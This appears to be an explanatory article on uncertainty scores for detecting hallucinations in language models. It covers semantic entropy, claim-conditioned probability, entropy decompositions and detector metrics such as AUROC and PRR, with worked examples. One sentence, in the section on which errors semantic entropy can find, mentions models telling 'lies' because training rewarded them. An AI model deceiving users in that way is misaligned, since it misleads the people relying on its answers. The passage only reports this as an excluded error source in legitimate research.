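# Uncertainty metrics for detecting hallucination, and how they separate missing knowledge from other causes of error

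## Hallucination, uncertainty and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that answers questions and writes prose by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text makes its output fluent, but not necessarily true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported by the material the model was supposed to use. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists consequences including invented legal precedents, untrue facts in news articles, and risks to life in medical fields such as radiology.

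Some methods aim to detect hallucinations without looking anything up. They compute an uncertainty score for each answer, which is higher when the answer seems less reliable, and the operator flags or withholds answers that score above a threshold. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reason that a model is more likely to make something up when it has to produce text where it lacks knowledge, so a measure of missing knowledge should indicate which parts are made up. However, a model can also be uncertain for reasons other than missing knowledge, and it can be confident but wrong.

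### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed several times. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. When models began answering questions without a source document, it came to mean false statements about the world.

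These meanings can conflict. Suppose a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries would call that a hallucination, but someone testing general knowledge would not. Liu and Gangal's group propose that every use of the term assumes a reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference. In their example, a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature and accurately describes his novels. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the whole answer counts as a hallucination.

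In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower definition of hallucination. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed doubt, but only four had done so in their own work. Under the narrower definition, a wrong guess that begins "I'm not sure, but maybe" is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. This distinction seems sensible, though most existing tests do not make it.

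For uncertainty scores, the more important division is between errors that move and errors that stay put. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, with identical instructions. They call such an error a confabulation: a hallucination that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats across samples, perhaps because its training text contained a common misconception. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for something close to the opposite, an error that no rewording of the question corrects. Here the word keeps the meaning Farquhar's group gave it.)

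### Where the probabilities come from

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. To write a longer answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

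The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.72. A long answer can have a low probability even when every token is likely. For example, twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36. For this reason, many scores use the average log-probability per token, which is about −0.05 for any number of tokens at 0.95.

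A program that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer each time it gets the same question. If it instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the answers vary, and we can measure the variation. For example, if seven of ten sampled answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the estimated distribution over answers is (0.7, 0.3). Sampled answers with the same meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", count as one answer and form a semantic cluster.

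Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each short question, which gives only a rough estimate of the model's answer distribution. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from the sample about 60% of the time. The spread of answers also depends on temperature, which controls the entropy of the next-token probabilities, according to the University of Washington course slides *Large Language Models*. Probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) at temperature 1 become about (0.94, 0.06) at temperature 0.5 and (0.67, 0.33) at temperature 2, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

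Entropy is the usual measure of spread. For a distribution p over answers y it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that puts everything on one answer has entropy 0. The distribution (0.7, 0.3) has 0.611 nats and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.693, the most that two answers allow.

A low entropy estimate means that the model's answers agree with each other. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has an estimated entropy of zero, even if that answer is wrong. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that this problem affects most current methods, because they measure a model's consistency and a model can be consistently wrong.

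Besides sampling-based scores, Kang and colleagues list scores from token probabilities, from the model's internal activations, and from asking the model whether its own answer is right. Some scores apply to the question as a whole and others to a particular answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reserve "uncertainty" for the first kind and "confidence" for the second. They point out that a model may have little uncertainty about a question but low confidence in the answer it gives, because random sampling sometimes produces an unlikely answer.

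### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty with two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. A dictionary would settle the second question (it means head), but further study wouldn't help them predict the toss of a fair coin.

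Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the question or the world. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from what the person or model does not know. Total uncertainty includes both.

With language models, aleatoric uncertainty takes two easily confused forms, output variability and input ambiguity. Output variability occurs when a question is clear but has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", where the only answer is insulin, with a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and several others are all defensible. Liu and Chen's survey gives an example of input ambiguity, "What is the capital of this country?", where nobody can tell which country is meant.

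Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that this is less clear-cut on closer inspection. Adding a new kind of information to the description of a case can remove uncertainty that looked like pure chance. Similarly, one word from the user resolves the unclear question about the capital without adding to the model's stored information about geography. The remedy therefore depends on the source of the uncertainty. Missing knowledge calls for a search or more training, an unclear question calls for asking the user to clarify, and a question with several right answers may need no remedy.

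### Two ways to put numbers on the difference

A single set of probabilities cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model might put half its probability on "head" and half on "tail" because a coin toss is random or because it hasn't learned the Swahili. Researchers have used two sources of additional information to tell these cases apart.

The first is a group of plausible models, called an ensemble. These might be networks from separate training runs, or versions of one network with parts randomly switched off. Where the data settle a question, plausible models should agree, and where they do not, the models should scatter. Let p₁ to p_M be the predictions of M models and p̄ their average. Then

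H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, since it is the uncertainty that remains once a model is chosen. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much one would learn about which model is right from seeing the true answer, and it is zero when all the models predict the same thing.

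If one model assigns two possible answers probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another assigns them (0.1, 0.9), their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy is 0.325 and the mutual information, which is the total minus the average, is 0.368. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the total and average entropy are both 0.693 and the mutual information is zero. A score based only on total entropy would be identical in the two cases, although the models' predictions differ in the first and are the same in the second.

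Ensembles take more compute because they run several models. Their results depend on which models are included. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, they will agree on it.

The second definition brings in the truth. Write p* for the true distribution over answers: all its weight on insulin for the first diabetes question, spread over several drugs for the second. The cross-entropy between p* and the model's prediction p is −Σ p*(y) ln p(y), the average penalty the model pays when answers come from p* and the penalty for each is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave. It splits as follows:

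cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Total uncertainty is again on the left. The entropy of the true distribution is the aleatoric part, which remains even for a perfect model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)], is the epistemic part. It is zero only when the prediction matches the true distribution. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the part of the loss that a model could still avoid.

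When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part, the KL divergence, is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. The divergence is 0.105 for a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 for one that assigns it 0.1. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.325, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the second model's confident error from the first model's confident correct answer.

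The two definitions agree on some cases and differ on others. The last column of the table compares the true distribution with the average prediction of the two models.

| Predictions of the two models | True distribution | Mutual information | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.693 |
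| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.303 |

In the last row, both models make the same confident error, so their mutual information is zero even though their distance from the truth is the largest in the table. Researchers disagree about which of these two quantities should be called epistemic uncertainty. Anyone with several models can compute the mutual information, but computing the distance from the truth requires p*, which is rarely available. Dai and colleagues note that a real case usually comes with only one observed outcome, which does not reveal the probabilities behind it. They therefore built simulated worlds, such as an invented peer-review process, in which they could calculate the exact chance that a paper with a given description gets accepted.

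### How a detector is scored

Because p* can't be determined for most questions, nearly all studies test an uncertainty score indirectly. They have the model answer questions that have reference answers, mark each answer right or wrong, compute its uncertainty score, and check whether the wrong answers got higher scores.

Word-for-word comparison with a reference answer rejects correct answers that are phrased differently, so many studies use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge also makes errors, which can distort the results. Studies must also decide how to score refusals. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, left refusals out of their test on short factual questions. In another of their tests, the questions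 were about things that do not exist, so declining to answer was the correct response.

Suppose a model answers six questions, three of them correctly, and two scoring methods each assign a confidence to every answer. Uncertainty is one minus confidence.

| Answer | Verdict | Confidence under score A | Confidence under score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.97 | 0.70 |
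| 3 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. Score A puts every pair in the correct order except answer 3 against answer 4, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

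The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, is closer to how someone might use a score. Start with all six answers, of which half are right. Drop the most uncertain answer, number 6, and three of the remaining five are right, or 60%. Dropping number 5 raises that to 75%. The next to go is number 4, which was right, so the share falls to 67%, and after that only right answers remain. Averaged over the six steps, the share of right answers is 0.753. An oracle that dropped all the wrong answers first would average 0.808, and dropping answers at random would leave the share at 0.5 on average. The PRR is the fraction of the possible gain that the score achieves:

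PRR = (0.753 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5) = 0.82

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle and 0 matches random rejection. A negative PRR means that uncertainty scores are higher for accurate predictions than for mistakes, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls such scores "perverse". Unlike AUROC, the PRR also works when quality comes in degrees, as with translations or summaries.

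Published PRR figures are not always comparable. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first half of the rejections, on the grounds that hardly anyone would throw away more than half of a model's answers. Under that rule, the same six answers give a PRR of about 0.61.

Score B ranks the answers in the same order as score A, so its AUROC and PRR are the same. The two scores differ in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. About 70% of the answers that a calibrated score rates at 0.7 should be correct. Score A has an average confidence of 0.94, but only half the answers are right. A doctor or lawyer who took its figures at face value would trust every answer, including the three errors. Score B is much better calibrated. Its top three answers have an average confidence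 of 0.67 and two of them are right, while its bottom three average 0.33 and one is right.

Studies usually measure calibration this way. They group answers of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, to get the expected calibration error. This error is 0.44 for score A if all six answers form one group, and zero for score B with the two groups of three. Six answers are far too few for a real estimate, and Dai and colleagues warn that errors inside a group can cancel each other out.

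A well-calibrated score can also rank answers badly. A score that gave 0.5 to every answer in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, making it useless for finding the errors. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough labelled answers, one can fit a curve that converts score A into something like score B, but the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it could never put answer 3 below answer 4.

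On many tasks, real detectors score well below the 0.89 in the example. Kang and colleagues tested a range of detectors on two models from 2024, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Asking LLaMA to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave an AUROC of 0.759 on trivia questions and 0.579 on school mathematics. A small scoring model trained on labelled answers reached 0.861 and 0.834. One score based on the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.503 on the mathematics and a PRR slightly below zero.

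A high AUROC can also come from answer length alone. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four tasks with three small models, and included answer length as a baseline. On a task where the model had to stick to a supplied text, the number of tokens in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-13B, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. Longer answers were more likely to contain hallucinations, with at least one in 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth. For the same model, the rankings of the scores also barely agreed across tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 means the same order. The three models date from 2023 because the supplied-text task had human labels only for answers from models of that period, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

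## Semantic entropy and claim-conditioned probability

A simple way to score a model's uncertainty is to compute the entropy of its answer probabilities, but these probabilities belong to strings of tokens, and many different strings can state the same fact. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. A model that gave the same three probabilities to "Paris", "Rome" and "London" would also have an entropy of 0.94, although it is far less sure of the answer. Treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer with probability 0.9 lowers the first model's entropy to 0.33, while the second model's stays at 0.94.

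Length also distorts the raw entropy, because long answers have low probabilities. Averaging the log-probability per token counteracts this, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, averaging had a large effect on questions whose reference answers varied in length, but none on trivia questions, where nearly all the reference answers were a word or a short phrase.

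Semantic entropy and claim-conditioned probability are meant to keep differences in wording from affecting the uncertainty score. Semantic entropy applies to whole short answers, while claim-conditioned probability applies to single claims within a longer text, where the model also selects which fact to mention next.

### How to compute semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after merging those that mean the same thing. The first step is to sample several answers to one question, usually about ten. Answers sampled at a very low temperature are nearly identical, while answers sampled at a high temperature are more often wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

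Next, a separate model checks which answers mean the same thing by testing for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932" entails "The bridge opened in 1932", but the second does not entail the first because it does not give the exact date. Two answers go into the same semantic cluster only if each entails the other. The checking model receives the question along with each answer, because "1932" alone is not a statement and entails nothing.

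Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program can skip most of the comparisons. It takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. If an answer matches none of them, the program puts it in a new cluster.

The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters. Suppose a model answers the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" ten times. Five answers amount to 1932, three to 1931 and two to 1923. The estimated distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so

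semantic entropy = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

If all ten answers had meant 1932, there would be one cluster and the entropy would be 0. If all ten had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

This score applies to the question rather than to any single answer. To test it as a detector, Farquhar and colleagues sampled one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, which usually gives something close to the model's most likely answer, and marked that answer right or wrong. In the bridge example, it would probably be 1932, which is right, but a detector with a threshold of 1 nat would still flag it.

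Counting answers this way requires only their text, so it works for models whose developers do not release token probabilities. Farquhar's group call this discrete semantic entropy. Their main version also uses the probabilities. It adds up the length-averaged probabilities of the answers in each cluster, then rescales the sums to total 1. For example, if "Paris" has a length-averaged probability of 0.8, "It's Paris" 0.7 and "London" 0.5, the cluster sums are 1.5 and 0.5. Rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. Counting the same three answers would give two thirds and one third, with an entropy of 0.64 nats.

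The 2023 formula instead averaged −ln p over the clusters, giving a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In the Paris example, where the clusters have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. The later version weights each cluster by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires.

All versions depend on the clustering. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their checking model correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning for 92.7% of the trivia answers and 95.5% of answers about a supplied passage. Some errors occur because the two-way test is strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". All were right, but they fell into two clusters, so the method classified them as a confabulation.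 Raw entropy, usually the worse measure, was correct in this case.

### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues first tested the method on OPT, a family of models from 2022, using about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions on supplied passages. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions. Much of the signal came from the number of clusters. With ten samples per trivia question, the model gave 1.89 different answers on average when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong, and counting the different answers was enough to give an AUROC of 0.79. On the passage questions, the model was right 82% of the time and rarely gave more than two different answers. The count had an AUROC of only 0.66 on these questions, so the sizes of the clusters mattered more.

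Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader study, published in *Nature* in 2024, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge from Wikipedia, biomedicine, real Google searches and school-level math word problems. They took 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 marked the models' answers against the reference answers.

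Three other methods served as comparisons. The first was raw entropy, averaged for length. The second, P(True), gives the model a list of its own sampled answers, prompts it to judge whether a proposed answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence. The third, embedding regression, trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer will be right. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for raw entropy and 0.687 for embedding regression. The gap of about 0.1 between semantic and raw entropy is the best evidence that wording was adding a lot of noise. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different set than the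 test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer work gives some reasons for caution. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, which makes their semantic entropy misleadingly low. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, sampling five answers per question, and found that semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. It used only 150 questions and very small models, so it is weak evidence about large ones. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, found that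 how well a detector works depends on both the task and the model.

### Which errors semantic entropy can find

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. They excluded three other sources of error: false beliefs learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions; "lies" that a model tells because training rewarded them; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Any of these can produce confident errors, which semantic entropy misses. They argue that such errors have different causes and need different remedies, and that calling them all "hallucination" is unhelpful.

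The tests did not separate arbitrary errors from consistent ones, because GPT-4 marked each answer only as right or wrong. The AUROC of 0.790 therefore measures how well semantic entropy detects errors of both kinds, though it cannot be expected to detect the consistent ones. Farquhar's group treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

They also suggest that confabulations make up a large share of the errors, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can in principle learn to recognize any kind of error. This argument is indirect, and embedding regression may have done badly because each classifier used a simple method and had at most 400 training examples per question set. Counting how many wrong answers stay the same across samples would be a more direct test.

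The score measures only how much the answers vary, so concluding that the model does not know the answer takes a further inference. Farquhar's group describe confabulations as hallucinations caused by a lack of knowledge, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* includes this cause in its definition, in which the model answers without enough knowledge and so gives conflicting answers. The inference seems reasonable for questions with one right answer. If a model gives three different opening years for a bridge, it has probably not learned the year very well.

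### Longer texts

A paragraph about someone's life contains many claims, and a model asked to write it again may choose different ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that when they regenerated a sentence of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession. The two versions differ in meaning, but we can't tell from this whether either is true.

Their solution was to turn each claim into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split these biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 of them to be false. For each claim, the model generated six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions. If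 more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the researchers set that question's uncertainty to the maximum. They also loosened the clustering rule, so that two answers counted as the same if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the researchers had discarded more than a fifth of the claims. The procedure takes a lot of computation, though. It requires 18 new answers per claim (three for each of six questions), or 2,700 for the 150 claims, in addition to splitting the text and writing the questions. The researchers report that writing good questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors.

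### Reducing the number of samples

Even for short answers, sampling ten times per question multiplies the compute needed. Comparing the answers adds relatively little, because a small model can do it. Li and colleagues likewise found that gathering the evidence for a score often takes more compute than calculating the score. One way to reduce the compute is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations. Another is to get a better estimate from fewer samples.

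With few samples, counting gives poor estimates. A single answer always forms one cluster, so its entropy is always 0. Two answers can give only 0 or 0.69. The estimates also tend to be too low, because rare meanings usually don't appear in a small sample.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) deals with this by Bayesian estimation. The method starts with a prior belief about how probability is divided among the possible meanings, updates it with each sampled answer, and uses the average entropy under the updated belief as the score. Suppose there are three possible meanings and the prior treats every such division as equally plausible. After two answers with the same meaning, the entropy calculated from the observed frequencies is 0, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.78 nats, because two answers are weak evidence that the other meanings are rare. After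 ten answers with the same meaning, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.47 nats.

The method also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the meaning "Paris" must have at least that probability, since other wordings can only add to it. With three possible meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.23 nats, however the remaining 0.05 is divided, so a single sample can be informative. Ciosek and colleagues say that conditioning on these lower bounds was key to their results.

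The number of meanings a question allows is unknown in practice, so the method estimates how often each number occurs from 200 questions in each set and averages over the possibilities. The variance of the belief about the entropy shows how uncertain the estimate still is. The adaptive version stops sampling when this variance is low enough, so harder questions get more samples.

The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and a 2025 Mistral model (24 billion), two of the three models tested. Each question had the same number of samples.

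| Samples per question | Llama 2, Bayesian | Llama 2, counting | Mistral, Bayesian | Mistral, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.670 | 0.682 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 0.763 | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.688 |

The benefit was greatest with one or two samples and had nearly disappeared by five for Mistral. Overall, the adaptive version needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. But one sample is not always enough. On the same trivia questions, the log-probability of Mistral's answer, which requires no extra sampling, had an AUROC of 0.672, better than the Bayesian estimate from one sample.

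The same experiments support a prediction by Farquhar's group that P(True) would become more competitive as models improved. On mathematics word problems its AUROC was 0.469 for Llama 2, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.843 for Mistral. Ciosek's group also found two bugs in the original code and fixed them before making their comparisons. One occasionally put identical answers into different clusters because the checking model made errors, and the other could make the probabilities of the sampled answers add up to more than 1.

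### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability requires less computation for long texts because it scores claims using the probabilities from the original run, without generating the text again. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes three reasons a model may be unsure of the next word. It may be unsure which kind of fact to give, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study. It may be choosing between wordings, such as "art" and "painting". Or it may be unsure of the fact itself, such as whether the field was painting or acting. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, so the method is meant to exclude the other two kinds.

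After the text "She was born in", a model might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.60, "1962" 0.30 and "1963" 0.10. If the program draws "1962", the raw probability of only 0.30 looks like serious doubt. But most of the remaining probability is on "Leeds", which is compatible with her being born in 1962. Only "1963" conflicts with the chosen year.

To sort the alternatives, a small entailment model compares the claim as written with the claim after swapping in each of the other words. It labels the new version as entailing the original, contradicting it, or neither. The score of the chosen word is then

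CCP(word) = probability of the alternatives that entail it / probability of the alternatives that entail or contradict it

The chosen word counts among those that entail it. Alternatives that neither entail nor contradict it, such as "Leeds", are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The score measures confidence, so higher is better.

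Fadeeva and colleagues calculate a claim's uncertainty by multiplying the scores of its words and subtracting the product from 1. A higher value means more uncertainty, whereas a higher word score means less. Function words such as "in" and "the" automatically score 1, so they have no effect. If "1962" scores 0.75 and every other word scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A second word with a score of 0.9 would raise it to 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325.

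Claim-conditioned probability tests entailment only from the alternative word to the chosen one, while semantic entropy requires it in both directions. If the model wrote that someone studied art, the alternative "painting" counts as agreement, because a person who studies painting studies art. If the model wrote "painting", the alternative "art" is compatible but does not imply painting, so it should drop out of the calculation.

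The full procedure uses a language model to split the text into claims and match each claim to the words that express it. It then scores the claims and highlights those above a threshold. In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrongly states that the singer Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards. Claim-conditioned probability highlights the number of awards, while the raw probability highlights a true claim.

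The method considers only the ten most likely alternatives at each position, or five for OpenAI's models, whose interface did not provide more. Its performance also depends on how much text the entailment model is given. Using only the words of the current claim worked best, with an AUROC of 0.66 for one model. Using the whole sentence so far reduced this to 0.59, because the shared text led the entailment model to classify almost every alternative as agreeing with the original.

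### The test on generated biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues had models write biographies of 100 famous people. They checked the English claims with FactScore, an automatic tool that looks claims up in Wikipedia. Human annotators checked the Chinese, Arabic and Russian claims. The table compares the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability with that of the best of four simpler scores: raw probability, average token probability, token entropy and a version of P(True).

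| Model and language | Who checked the claims | Claim-conditioned probability | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | FactScore | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | FactScore | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | FactScore | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | FactScore | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | people | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | people | 0.66 | 0.61 |
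| GPT-4, Arabic | people | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | people | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Claim-conditioned probability ranked first every time, which suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty it removes were noise. The scores are modest, and for the two OpenAI models they are not far above chance. Those models made few errors (15 of the 200 GPT-4 claims checked were false, or 7.5%), and for GPT-4 the difference between 0.56 and 0.55 is well within the margin of error.

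Part of the problem was the quality of the labels. When people checked 100 of the English claims from Vicuna, FactScore agreed with them only 77% of the time. Measured against the human labels, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best simpler score and 0.72 for FactScore. Only about 30 of the 100 claims were false, so the lead over FactScore could easily be due to chance. Even matching FactScore is surprising, because FactScore has access to Wikipedia and claim-conditioned probability is computed without looking anything up.

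The method caught a model's false claim that Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner, died on 20 October 1958, giving it an uncertainty of 0.82. She died on 2 October. It missed a claim that Stephen Hawking showed an early aptitude for science, which had an uncertainty of only 0.19, although the annotators marked it false because he did poorly at school at first. People often write this about famous scientists, so a model can produce it with confidence whether or not it is true of a particular one.

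The main advantage of claim-conditioned probability is speed. Writing and scoring the biographies took 8% longer than with raw probabilities, or 3% longer with a smaller entailment model that worked just as well. These figures exclude the time OpenAI's models took to split the text into claims. Unlike discrete semantic entropy, the method needs access to token probabilities. Fadeeva's group did not test semantic entropy on the biographies, so the results don't show which method finds more false claims.

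### Questions with several right answers

Neither metric shows whether answers vary because the model lacks knowledge or because several answers are right. Suppose someone asks a model ten times which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. It recommends metformin five times, a sulfonylurea three times and another suitable drug twice, all of which are defensible answers. The clusters have sizes 5, 3 and 2, so the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. This is the same as for the ten answers about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, at least half of which were wrong.

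Semantic entropy estimates total uncertainty over meanings. If the true distribution over suitable drugs were also (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the KL divergence would be zero, while for the bridge it would be 0.69. Kuhn et al. chose not to use mutual information, the other measure of epistemic uncertainty, because estimating it for very large models is hard and takes a lot of computation. Farquhar et al. and Ciosek et al. also state that they do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and both expect that doing so would improve the method.

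The original tests could not reveal much of this problem, because most of their questions had only one right answer.

Claim-conditioned probability is affected differently, because it depends on the entailment model. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry. Suppose a model has generated "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in" and assigns each subject a probability of 0.5. If the entailment model classifies the two as compatible, the chosen word scores 1, as it should. If it classifies them as contradictory, the word scores 0.5. A model that lacked information about Curie's field and was split evenly between physics and medicine could produce the same 0.5.

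## Separating unclear questions from missing knowledge

When a model's answers vary, one way to find the cause is to clarify the question and ask it again. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If the answers stop varying once the question names the film, the original wording caused the variation. If they still vary, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

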